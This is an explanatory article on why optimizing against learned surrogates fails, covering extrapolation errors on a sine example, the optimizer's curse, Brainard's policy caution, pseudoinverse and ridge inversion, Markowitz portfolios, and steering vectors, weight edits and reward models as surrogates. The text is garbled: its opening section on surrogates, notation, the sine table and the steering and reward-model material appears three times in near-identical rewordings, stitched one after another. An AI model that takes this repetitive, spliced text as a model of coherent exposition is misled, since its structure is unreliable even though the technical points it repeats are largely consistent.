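# Why optimizing against learned surrogates of intervention effects fails

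## Surrogates, interventions and inversion

A surrogate is a model that predicts the effect of changing a system, so that people can compare many possible changes without making them. Surrogates are most useful when testing a change requires a laboratory, a factory run or a slow simulation. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, wanted to choose the heights and radii of four tiny cylinders so that a surface would reflect a target spectrum of radiation. Their electromagnetic simulator could simulate about 1,000 designs a day on one processor core, and the comparison they had planned would have taken 400 days. They trained a set of neural networks on simulated designs, and these networks produced thousands of predictions a second.

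When someone uses the surrogate to search for the change with the best predicted effect, the search tends to select changes whose effects the surrogate overestimates, so the real result falls short of the prediction. This problem, called surrogate exploitation, has occurred in economics, engineering design and attempts to alter the behaviour of language models.

### Notation

An intervention x is a deliberate change to a system, such as a new wing shape, a different dose, or an edit to a neural network. Its true effect is f(x). Finding f(x) requires a true evaluation, which means carrying out x and measuring the result. The data are pairs (x, y), where y is the measured effect of x, possibly with noise. The surrogate f̂ ("f-hat") is a function fitted to those pairs, usually by minimizing the mean squared difference between f̂(x) and y. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,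 2025) sets up the problem in much the same way, with a dataset that stays fixed during the search. When the goal is a particular effect rather than the largest one, t denotes that target.

An intervention is off-distribution when it is unlike the interventions in the data. With a single variable, this mostly means a value outside the range the data cover. With many variables it is harder to notice, because each variable can have an ordinary value while the combination is unlike any in the data. The data constrain f̂ only weakly for such interventions, so its predictions depend largely on the form of the model and chance details of its training.

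### Three uses of a surrogate

The simplest use is ranking, which means computing f̂ for each candidate on a list and taking the one with the highest score. Constrained maximization searches over every x within some limit on its size or its distance from known cases. A common method is gradient ascent, which starts from a known x and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases f̂ fastest. Exact inversion starts from the target t and solves f̂(x) = t for x, or gets f̂(x) as close to t as possible.

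A sine curve shows all three going wrong. Let f(x) = sin x, and let the data cover the range from −π to π. Suppose that f̂ matches the sine exactly inside that range and continues beyond each end as a straight line with the slope the curve has there. Moving left from −π, the line rises without limit, while the true curve rises to 1 and then falls.

| Use | Problem | Solution | Predicted effect | True effect |
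|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Highest f̂ among −6, −2, 1 and 2 | x = −6 | 2.86 | 0.28 |
| Constrained maximization | Highest f̂ between −2π and 2π | x = −2π | 3.14 | 0 |
| Exact inversion | f̂(x) = 3 | x = −6.14 | 3 | 0.14 |

Within the range of the data, the same surrogate gives good answers. Ranking picks x = 2, which is the best of the four, and maximization finds the true peak at π/2. Inversion for a target of 3 also stops at π/2, where the predicted effect is 1, so the shortfall is clear before anyone runs a trial. Going outside the data can also work. For a target of 0.6, the straight line gives x = −3.74, where the true effect is 0.56, because the line and the curve are still close together so near the edge of the data.

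Ren and colleagues tested this case by fitting a small neural network to the sine curve on the same range and searching for inputs that would give 0.6. In one training run, the network's output stayed small outside the data, and the best solutions were sound. When they repeated the experiment, the network learned sloping lines beyond both ends of the data. Some of the solutions then lay outside the range and had an error of 0.7 when evaluated on the true function. When a penalty kept the search within the range, the error fell to 0.004, the network's ordinary fitting error.

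The penalty is zero inside the range of the data and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. On a harder task, choosing how to throw a ball so that it lands at a given spot, the penalty cut the error of the best of 200 solutions from 4.78 to about 0.0000035. On a robot-arm task it made little difference, because the error was already near a millionth without it. The region where the penalty is zero is a box, and Ren and colleagues note that the penalty may work less well when the data do not fill that box.

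Solving f̂ for x differs from training a second network to output x when given t. The second network can fail when more than one x produces the same effect. For example, the sine equals 0.6 at two points between −π and π, x = 0.64 and x = 2.50. A network trained on squared error tends towards their average, 1.57, where the true effect is 1 instead of 0.6.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the chosen point

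For exact inversion, one line of algebra shows where the trouble comes from:

f(x) − t = [f̂(x) − t] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The left side is the true miss. The search shrinks the first bracket but does not control the second, which is the surrogate's error at x. If the search reduces the first bracket to zero, the true miss equals that error. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* reaches the same conclusion for laser pulses, where a generator can satisfy the surrogate while its error in the physics simulator stays large.

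## Surrogates, interventions and inversion

A surrogate is a model that predicts what a change to a system would do, so that people can compare many changes without making them. Surrogates are most useful where testing a change requires a laboratory, a factory run or a slow simulation. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, wanted to choose the heights and radii of four tiny cylinders so that a surface would reflect a chosen spectrum of radiation. Their electromagnetic simulator could process about 1,000 designs a day on one processor core, and their planned comparison would have taken 400 days. A set of neural networks trained on simulated designs produced thousands of predictions a second.

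When someone uses a surrogate to choose a change, the search for the best predicted effect tends to settle on changes whose effects the surrogate overestimates, so the real result falls short of the prediction. This problem, called surrogate exploitation, has appeared in economics, engineering design and attempts to alter the behaviour of language models.

### Notation

An intervention x is a deliberate change to a system, such as a new wing shape, a different dose or an edit to a neural network. Its true effect is f(x). Finding f(x) requires a true evaluation, which means carrying out x and measuring the result. The data are pairs (x, y), where y is the effect measured for x, perhaps with some noise. The surrogate f̂ ("f-hat") is a function fitted to those pairs, usually by minimizing the average squared difference between f̂(x) and y. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,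 2025) sets the problem up in much this way, with a dataset that stays fixed during the search. When the goal is a particular effect rather than the largest one, t is the target effect.

An intervention is off-distribution when it is unlike the interventions in the data. With a single variable, this mostly means a value outside the range of the data. With many variables, it is harder to see, because each variable can have an ordinary value while the combination is unlike any in the dataset. In either case, the data only weakly constrain f̂ at that intervention, so its predictions there depend largely on the form of the model and incidental details of its training.

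### Three uses of a surrogate

The simplest use is ranking, which computes f̂ for each candidate on a list and takes the one with the highest score. Constrained maximization instead searches over every x within some limit on its size or its distance from known cases. A common method is gradient ascent, which starts from a known x and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction in which f̂ rises fastest. Exact inversion starts from the target t and solves f̂(x) = t for x, or gets f̂(x) as close to t as possible.

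A sine curve shows all three going wrong. Let f(x) = sin x, and let the data cover the range from −π to π. Suppose f̂ matches f exactly inside that range and continues beyond each end as a straight line with the slope f has at that endpoint. As x decreases below −π, f̂ rises without limit, while f rises to 1 and then falls.

| Use | Problem | Solution | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
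| Ranking | Highest f̂ among −6, −2, 1 and 2 | x = −6 | 2.86 | 0.28 |
| Constrained maximization | Highest f̂ between −2π and 2π | x = −2π | 3.14 | 0 |
| Exact inversion | f̂(x) = 3 | x = −6.14 | 3 | 0.14 |

Within the range of the data, the same surrogate gives good answers. Ranking picks x = 2, which is the best of the four, and maximization finds the true peak at π/2. Inversion for a target of 3 also stops at π/2, where the predicted effect is 1, so the shortfall is clear before anyone runs a trial. Extrapolation can also work close to the edge of the data. For a target of 0.6, the straight line gives x = −3.74, where the true effect is 0.56, because the line and the curve are still close together there.

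Ren and colleagues ran this case with a real network. They fitted a small one to the sine curve on the same range and searched for inputs that would give 0.6. In one training run, the network's output stayed small outside the data, and the best solutions were sound. In a second run, the network learned sloping lines at both ends, and some of the solutions lay outside the range, with an error of 0.7 when checked against the true sine curve. When a penalty kept the search within the range, the error fell to 0.004, the network's ordinary fitting error.

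The penalty is zero inside the range of the data and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. On a harder task, choosing how to throw a ball to land at a given spot, the penalty cut the error of the best of 200 solutions from 4.78 to about 0.0000035. It made little difference on a robot-arm task, where the error was already near a millionth without it. The penalty treats the data as filling a box, and may work less well when the data don't fill one.

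Solving f̂ for x is different from training a second network to predict x from t. The second method has its own weakness when several values of x produce the same t. For example, the sine equals 0.6 at both x = 0.64 and x = 2.50 between −π and π. A network trained on squared error tends towards their average, 1.57, where the true effect is 1 rather than 0.6.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the chosen point

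For exact inversion, one line of algebra shows where the trouble comes from:

f(x) − t = [f̂(x) − t] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The left side is the true miss. The search shrinks the first bracket but doesn't control the second, which is the surrogate's error at x with its sign reversed. If the search succeeds completely, only that error remains, and it can be any size. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) likewise concludes that, in fusion experiments, a pulse can meet the target on the surrogate while its error in the physics simulator stays large.

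In *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025) start from a squared version of this identity and measure how much it can matter. They tried to recover a porous material's permeability from the pressure of the fluid inside it. Gradient search from a random start ended with a relative error of 0.876 in the pressure. Confining the search to materials that a second network had learned to generate from the training data reduced the error to 0.023. In a variant where permeability took only two values, the same restriction made a much smaller difference, reducing the error from 0.052 to 0.011.

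Ranking has the same weakness, even when the surrogate has a high accuracy score. For example, a surrogate might score 10,000 candidates whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is exactly right about all of them except the worst, which it scores just above 1, its R² (the share of the variation in true values that it accounts for) is about 0.999, but ranking picks the worst candidate. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove that, in general, R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the top-ranked candidate is the worst possible, and that a surrogate with a very poor R² can pick the best.

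An average weights every candidate equally, but the search uses only one, chosen for its high score. A score can be high because the true effect is large or because the error is large and positive, and selection favours both. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it happens even when the errors are random and average to zero. A search that can move freely through x adds a second problem, because it can reach regions with no data to test f̂.

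Keeping the search close to the data helps, but it can also rule out better designs. *Designs from data* (Kumar and Geng, 2021) points out that a design better than anything in the dataset usually has to differ from it at least somewhat.

Ranking and maximization depend only on the order of the surrogate's predictions, while inversion needs the predicted values to be right at the solution. If 10 is added to every prediction, ranking and maximization return the same x as before, but inversion returns a wrong answer or none. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue for training surrogates directly on the order of candidates.

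### Steering vectors, weight edits and reward models

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or the activations. A steering vector v is a list of the same length. The user multiplies it by a strength α and adds the result to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. A common way to compute v is to take the average activations on examples of a behaviour and subtract the average on counterexamples.

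The intervention x is the scaled vector αv. The surrogate may be a probe or an effect map. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the hidden state, and its weights then serve as v. An effect map predicts from v how measured features of the output will change. The true evaluation is to generate text with the vector applied and score it for both the intended effect and damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) scored 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on how clearly the target concept appeared and on side effects such as lost fluency, knowledge and mathematical skill. No activation steering method, on either of the two models tested, expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without doing more damage overall.

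A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it stays in place for every later prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example of making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They treat one matrix W in a middle layer as a memory that maps a "key" vector to a "value" vector. They then find a key k for the Space Needle and a value v that leads the model to answer "Paris", and compute a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Here x is Δ, the surrogate is the description of the layer as a linear memory, and the calculation is an exact inversion.

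The true evaluation tests the edited model on the original question, paraphrases of it and unrelated questions. The unrelated questions are hard to score against an answer key because the model may have disagreed with the key before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that an unedited Llama 3 model agreed with a standard benchmark's key on only about a third of 2,000 such questions. They recommend comparing the model's output before and after the edit rather than using the key.

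A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual form, in which the reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The intervention is the choice of a response or, when developers train a language model against the scores, the choice of a policy, which is the language model's probability of giving each possible response. The reward model is the surrogate, and asking people to rate the responses is the true evaluation. Developers usually maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so this is a case of constrained maximization. Inversion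 to an absolute score would mean little, because adding a constant to every r leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged.

### Interventional and observational data

Pairs (x, y) can be interventional, where someone set x and then measured y, or observational, where x varied on its own and someone recorded it along with y. A falling barometer goes with rain, so a surrogate fitted to weather records will predict rain well from the needle's position. But it will also wrongly predict that turning the needle by hand brings rain. A search over needle positions would rely on this error, and adding more weather records would not fix it.

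*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature whose effect on a language model differed from what its activations suggested. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a small number of active features out of many thousands. It was active on the names of months, but using its direction as a steering vector made the model write the digits of years instead of writing about months. The feature was in fact active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year tends to come next. Chalnev and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often it does.

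## Surrogates, interventions and inversion

A surrogate is a model that predicts what a change to a system would do, so people can compare many possible changes without making any of them. Surrogates are most useful where a real trial needs a laboratory, a factory run or a slow simulation. In *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020) wanted to choose the heights and radii of four tiny cylinders so that a surface would reflect a chosen spectrum of radiation. Their electromagnetic simulator could test about 1,000 designs a day on one processor core, and their planned comparison would have taken 400 days. They trained a set of neural networks on simulated designs, and these networks produced thousands of predictions a second.

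When someone uses a surrogate to choose the intervention with the best predicted effect, they tend to pick one whose effect the surrogate overestimates, so the real result falls short of the prediction. This is called surrogate exploitation, and it has occurred in economics, engineering design and attempts to alter the behaviour of language models.

### Notation

An intervention x is a deliberate change to a system, such as a new wing shape, a different dose or an edit to a neural network. Its true effect is f(x). Finding f(x) requires a true evaluation, which means carrying out x and measuring the result. The data are pairs (x, y), where y is the measured effect of x, possibly with some noise. The surrogate f̂ ("f-hat") is a function fitted to those pairs, usually by minimizing the average squared difference between f̂(x) and y. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,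 2025) sets up the problem in much this way, with a dataset that stays fixed during the search. When the goal is a particular effect rather than the largest one, t is that target.

An intervention is off-distribution when it is unlike the interventions in the data. With a single variable, this mostly means a value outside the range of the data. With many variables, it is harder to detect, because each variable can have an ordinary value while the combination is unlike any in the dataset. In either case, the data constrain f̂ only weakly, so its predictions depend largely on the form of the model and chance details of its training.

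### Three uses of a surrogate

The simplest use is ranking, which means computing f̂ for each candidate on a list and taking the one with the highest score. Constrained maximization searches over every x within some limit on its size or its distance from known cases. A common method is gradient ascent, which starts from a known x and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases f̂ fastest. Exact inversion solves f̂(x) = t for x, where t is the target, or gets f̂(x) as close to t as possible.

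A sine curve shows how all three can go wrong. Let f(x) = sin x, with data from −π to π. Suppose that f̂ matches f exactly inside that range and continues beyond each end as a straight line with the curve's slope at that end. As x decreases below −π, the line rises without limit, while the true curve rises to 1 and then falls.

| Use | Problem | Solution | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
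| Ranking | Highest f̂ among −6, −2, 1 and 2 | x = −6 | 2.86 | 0.28 |
| Constrained maximization | Highest f̂ between −2π and 2π | x = −2π | 3.14 | 0 |
| Exact inversion | f̂(x) = 3 | x = −6.14 | 3 | 0.14 |

Within the range of the data, the same surrogate gives good answers. Ranking picks x = 2, which is the best of the four, and maximization finds the true peak at π/2. Inversion for a target of 3 also returns π/2, where the predicted effect is 1, so the shortfall is clear before anyone runs a trial. Going outside the range does not always cause a large error either. For a target of 0.6, the straight line gives x = −3.74, where the true effect is 0.56, because the line and the curve are still close together so near the edge of the data.

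Ren and colleagues tested this case with a real network, fitting a small one to the sine curve on the same range and searching for inputs that would give 0.6. In one training run, the network's output stayed small outside the range, and the best solutions were sound. In a second run, the network learned sloping lines at both ends, and some of the solutions lay outside the range, with an error of 0.7 when checked against the true function. When a penalty kept the search within the range, the error fell to 0.004, the network's ordinary fitting error.

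The penalty is zero inside the range of the data and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. On a harder task, choosing how to throw a ball so that it lands at a given spot, the penalty cut the error of the best of 200 solutions from 4.78 to about 0.0000035. It made little difference on a robot-arm task because the error was already near a millionth without it. The penalty treats the data as filling a box, so it may work less well when they don't.

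Solving f̂ for x differs from training a second network to output x directly from t. The second network can miss the target when several values of x produce the same effect. For example, between −π and π the sine equals 0.6 at x = 0.64 and x = 2.50. A network trained on squared error tends towards their average, 1.57, where the true effect is 1 rather than 0.6.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the chosen point

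For exact inversion, one line of algebra shows where the trouble comes from:

f(x) − t = [f̂(x) − t] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The left side is the true miss. The search shrinks the first bracket but does not control the second, which is the gap between truth and surrogate at x. If the search succeeds completely, that gap is all that remains, and it can be any size. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) likewise concludes that, in fusion experiments, a pulse can meet the target on the surrogate while its error in the physics simulator stays large.

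Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, start from a squared version of this identity and measure how large its effect can be. They tried to recover the permeability of a porous material from the pressure of the fluid inside it. Gradient search from a random start ended with a relative error of 0.876 in the pressure. When they restricted the search to materials that a second network had learned to generate from the training data, the error was 0.023. The gap was much smaller in a variant where permeability took only two values, with an error of 0.052 without the restriction and 0.011 with it.

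Ranking has the same weakness, even when the surrogate is highly accurate overall. Suppose 10,000 candidates have true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate scores all of them correctly except the worst, which it scores just above 1. Its R², the share of the variation in true values that it accounts for, is about 0.999, but ranking picks the worst candidate. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that, in general, R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the top-ranked candidate is the worst possible. They also prove that a surrogate with a very poor R² can pick the best candidate.

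An average gives every candidate the same weight, whereas the search picks one candidate for its high score. A score can be high because the true effect is large or because the error is large and positive, and selection favours both. This happens even when the errors are random and average zero, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. A search that can move freely through x can also reach regions with no data to test f̂.

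Keeping the search close to the data helps, but it can also limit how much the search improves on the data. Kumar and Geng (2021) point out in *Designs from data* that a design better than anything in the dataset usually has to differ from it at least somewhat.

The three uses also need different kinds of accuracy. Ranking and maximization need the candidates to be in the right order, while inversion needs the predicted values to be right at the solution. Adding 10 to every prediction doesn't change the x that ranking and maximization return, but it makes inversion return a wrong answer or none. For ranking and maximization, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* for training surrogates directly on order.

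### Steering vectors, weight edits and reward models

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or the activations. A steering vector v is a list of the same length, which the user multiplies by a strength α and adds to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs. This doesn't change the model's parameters. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on examples of a behaviour and subtract the average on counterexamples.

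The intervention x is the scaled vector αv. The surrogate may be a probe or an effect map. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the hidden state, and its weights serve as v. An effect map predicts from v how measured features of the output will change. A true evaluation involves generating text with the vector applied and scoring it for both the intended effect and damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on how clearly the target concept appeared and on side effects such as lost fluency, knowledge and mathematical skill. On both models they tested, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without doing more damage overall.

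A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it applies to every later prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example of making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They treat one matrix W in a middle layer as a memory that returns a "value" vector for each "key" vector. They find a key k for the Space Needle and a value v that leads the model to answer "Paris", then compute a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Here x is Δ, the surrogate is the linear-memory model of the layer, and solving for Δ inverts that surrogate exactly.

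The true evaluation tests the edited model on the original question, paraphrases of it and unrelated questions. Unrelated facts are hard to test. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that, before any edit, a Llama 3 model agreed with a standard benchmark's answer key on only about a third of 2,000 such questions. They recommend comparing the model's output before and after the edit instead.

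A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual form, in which the model gives each response a score r and predicts that people prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The intervention is the choice of a response or, when developers train a language model against the scores, the choice of a policy, which is the language model's probability of giving each possible response. The reward model is the surrogate, and asking people to rate the responses is the true evaluation. Developers usually maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so this is a case of constrained maximization. Inversion to an absolute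 score would mean little, because adding a constant to every r leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged.

### Interventional and observational data

The pairs (x, y) can be interventional, meaning someone set x and then measured y, or observational, meaning x varied without intervention and someone recorded both. A falling barometer tends to precede rain, so a surrogate fitted to weather records will predict rain well from the needle's position. But it will also predict, wrongly, that turning the needle by hand brings rain. A search over needle positions would rely on this error, and more weather records would not correct it.

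In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) studied a language model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes a hidden state as a small number of active features out of many thousands. One feature was active on the names of months, but using its direction as a steering vector made the model write the digits of years. On a closer look, the feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year tends to come next. Chalnev and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it shows that a feature's activation pattern can be a poor guide to its steering effect, but not how often this happens. For their own effect map, they collected interventional data by inserting 50,000 steering vectors and measuring how the generated text changed.

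Other surrogates are harder to place. A probe learns from activations recorded while the model reads text, so its data are observational. To find out where a model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject of a sentence and restored single hidden states to see which ones brought the right answer back. These interventions changed activations, but their edits change weights. Reward models learn from responses that people have judged, but a policy trained against the scores may write kinds of responses that no one judged.

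Interventional data rule out the barometer mistake but don't solve the off-distribution problem. Even if every point on the sine curve between −π and π came from a careful experiment, the straight-line extrapolations outside that range would be just as wrong.

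## Estimation error in economics and decision analysis, 1967–2006

A surrogate with the right form, fitted to data from the right range, can still mislead a search because its coefficients are estimates. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates to lower inflation knows only roughly how far inflation will fall for each point it adds. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that a policy-maker in this position should often do less than the instrument's average effect would suggest.

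### One instrument of uncertain strength

Suppose a policy-maker wants to close a gap t, and each unit of an action x closes k units of it. Nobody knows k exactly, but it has mean g and variance v. Inverting the average effect gives x = t/g, which closes the gap on average. In any single case the result will miss, and a larger x makes the typical miss larger. The expected squared miss is

E[(t − kx)²] = (t − gx)² + vx²

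The first term is the square of the average shortfall, and the second is the variance that the action itself creates. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives Brainard's formula:

x = gt/(g² + v)

With g = 1 and v = 0.25, the best action is 0.8t. An action of t would hit the target on average, with a variance of 0.25t². An action of 0.8t falls short by 0.2t on average, which adds 0.04t² to the expected squared miss, but it cuts the variance to 0.16t². The total falls from 0.25t² to 0.20t².

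Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes the rule as the full response t/g multiplied by 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of k divided by its mean. Under this rule, the policy-maker makes 99% of the full response when the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, and half when it is as large as the mean.

Only uncertainty about the instrument has this effect. Random shocks to the economy that don't depend on what the bank does make the outcome less predictable, but they add the same amount to the expected squared miss for every x, so the best x stays the same. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and they had relied on it since the 1950s.

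A cautious bank can still close the gap over time. In Martin's model, the bank acts, sees what happened to inflation and acts again. If shocks to inflation don't fade on their own, a bank that makes 80% of the full response each period expects 20% of the original gap to remain after one period and 4% after two.

Brainard also found that a policy-maker should generally use every available instrument, even with only one target. If two instruments have independent strengths, each with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the best plan applies 4/9 of t with each. The expected squared miss is then 0.11t², compared with 0.20t² for one instrument alone. Because the instruments' errors partly cancel, the policy-maker can also act more strongly in total.

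Later work found cases where caution is the wrong response. Brainard's model has a single period, so it leaves out uncertainty about how long a shock will last. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, included this uncertainty in a small model of the Australian economy and found that the best response to most types of shock was stronger when the parameters were uncertain. If a central bank underreacts to a shock that persists, it has a larger problem in later periods.

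Dupraz and colleagues, writing for the Banque de France, raise a different objection, that people learn how the central bank behaves. If firms expect a muted response to inflation, they expect more inflation and set higher prices, which adds to the problem the bank is trying to solve. In the limiting case, the bank raises rates as much as it would have without caution, and inflation is further from its target. This objection doesn't apply to a turbine blade or a matrix of weights, because neither forms expectations about the person adjusting it. The first objection might apply if an engineer makes a series of changes and errors carry over from one to the next.

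### Many instruments and the pseudoinverse

With several instruments and several effects, the simplest surrogate is a matrix. An intervention x is a row of numbers, one for each instrument, and its true effects are xM, where M gives the strength of each instrument's influence on each effect. M is unknown, so the surrogate is an estimate M̂ = M + E, where E is the estimation error.

An intervention x that is predicted to hit a target t exactly solves xM̂ = t. An ordinary matrix inverse can be used to find x only when M̂ is square and no combination of instruments cancels out to zero effect. The pseudoinverse, M̂⁺, exists for any matrix. The intervention x = tM̂⁺ brings the predicted effects as close to t as M̂ allows, and if several interventions come equally close, it is the smallest of them. Researchers later used the same calculation to compute steering vectors from a fitted effect map.

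The predicted effect is tM̂⁺M̂, and the realized effect is tM̂⁺M. Since M = M̂ − E, the difference is simple:

realized effect − predicted effect = −tM̂⁺E

The size of the miss depends on the singular values of M̂. M̂ can be broken down into separate mixes of instruments, each of which moves only its own mix of effects. A singular value measures how far one unit of an instrument mix moves its mix of effects. The pseudoinverse divides the target for each mix of effects by the matching singular value, so a singular value of 0.01 turns a target of 1 into an instrument setting of 100. That setting then multiplies the error in E. The miss is at most the length of t times the size of E, divided by the smallest nonzero singular value.

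An error that is harmless for a strong instrument can also be most of the estimated strength of a weak one. Suppose two instruments each affect only their own target, with true strengths of 1 and 0.1. The surrogate estimates these strengths as 1 and 0.05, and the target values are (1, 1). Exact inversion of the surrogate gives x = (1, 20). The predicted effect is exactly (1, 1), but the realized effect is (1, 2).

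Ridge regularization, which replaces the exact inversion with a compromise, reduces this problem. It chooses x to minimize

|t − xM̂|² + λ|x|²

where λ is a penalty on the size of the intervention. For a lever of estimated strength s, exact inversion multiplies the target by 1/s, and ridge multiplies it by s/(s² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the strong lever hardly changes, from 1 to 0.99, while the push on the weak one falls from 20 to 4. The realized effect is about (0.99, 0.4). This undershoots the second target by 0.6, where exact inversion overshot it by 1.

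Ridge isn't always better. If the second strength is overestimated by the same amount, at 0.15, exact inversion comes closer.

| Estimate of second strength | Method | Intervention | Realized effect | Squared miss on second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Exact inversion | (1, 20) | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | Ridge | (0.99, 4) | (0.99, 0.40) | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | Exact inversion | (1, 6.67) | (1, 0.67) | 0.11 |
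| 0.15 | Ridge | (0.99, 4.62) | (0.99, 0.46) | 0.29 |

If the two estimates are equally likely, the average squared miss on the second target is about 0.56 for exact inversion and 0.33 for ridge. Most of the difference comes from the underestimate. An estimate that is 0.05 too low makes the push twice as large as it should be, while one that is 0.05 too high makes it only a third too small.

Ridge does worse than exact inversion when the surrogate is accurate. If the estimate is exactly 0.1, exact inversion hits the target and ridge gets halfway. The result also depends on λ. With λ = 0.0025, the realized effects on the second target are 1.0 and 0.6 for the two estimates, and the average squared miss is 0.08. That is partly luck, since the underestimate and the penalty cancel exactly in the first case. But 0.0025 is also the variance of the two estimates, which is a sensible starting value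 for λ because Brainard's formula for one lever, gt/(g² + v), is the ridge solution with λ = v. For a full matrix, if the errors are independent, average zero and all have the same variance, the right penalty is that variance times the number of effects in the target.

People also use ridge when fitting the surrogate, where it can create the problem instead of reducing it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which an agency sends refugees to city A or city B. A refugee's chance of doing well depends on one personal characteristic, which has the same benefit b in both cities, so no assignment can improve the average outcome. But nearly everyone in the past went to B, so one can't tell from the data whether the characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, so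 it assigns b/2 to each explanation.

These coefficients predict well for people sent to B, who make up almost all the data. But they imply that people with a high value of the characteristic belong in B and those with a low value in A. The surrogate predicts that sorting people this way will bring an average gain of about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. Refitting on new data gives nearly the same coefficients, so the estimates look reliable. An agency that measured v by refitting and applied Brainard's formula would find little reason for caution, because the error is almost entirely bias, which the variance does not include.

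### Portfolios that maximize error

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets when an investor cares only about the mean and variance of the portfolio's return. The solution multiplies the expected returns by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each asset's return varies and how far the assets move together. Investors know neither input, so they estimate both from past returns and invert the estimated matrix, a practice that long predates its use on neural networks.

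*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives a small example of the result. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%, and the correlation between their returns is 0.99. The assets have the same figures, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9% instead of 8%, the calculation puts 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed holdings of the second to buy more of the first.

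The investor would expect this portfolio to return 14.4% a year. Its true expected return is still 8%, because both assets return 8% and the weights add up to 100%, but its volatility rises to about 26%. The two assets are nearly identical, so the difference between their returns varies very little, and one singular value of the covariance matrix is 199 times smaller than the other. Inverting the matrix therefore turns a one-point error in the estimated difference into a very large position.

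In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) identified the main fault of mean-variance optimization as its "tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". He wrote that unconstrained optimization could do worse than investing equally in every asset. This helped to explain why many professional investors ignored a method that economists admired. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) calls optimized portfolios "error maximized" and says that small changes in the inputs often produce large changes in the portfolio.

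Michaud thought investors should keep using optimization because it combined their goals and constraints better than many improvised methods did. He recommended adjusting the inputs and limiting the weights. In the two-asset example, banning negative weights nearly eliminates the loss from the estimation error, though the error itself is unchanged. The investor puts everything in the first asset, expecting a 9% return and getting 8%, with a volatility of 20%, almost exactly that of the best portfolio.

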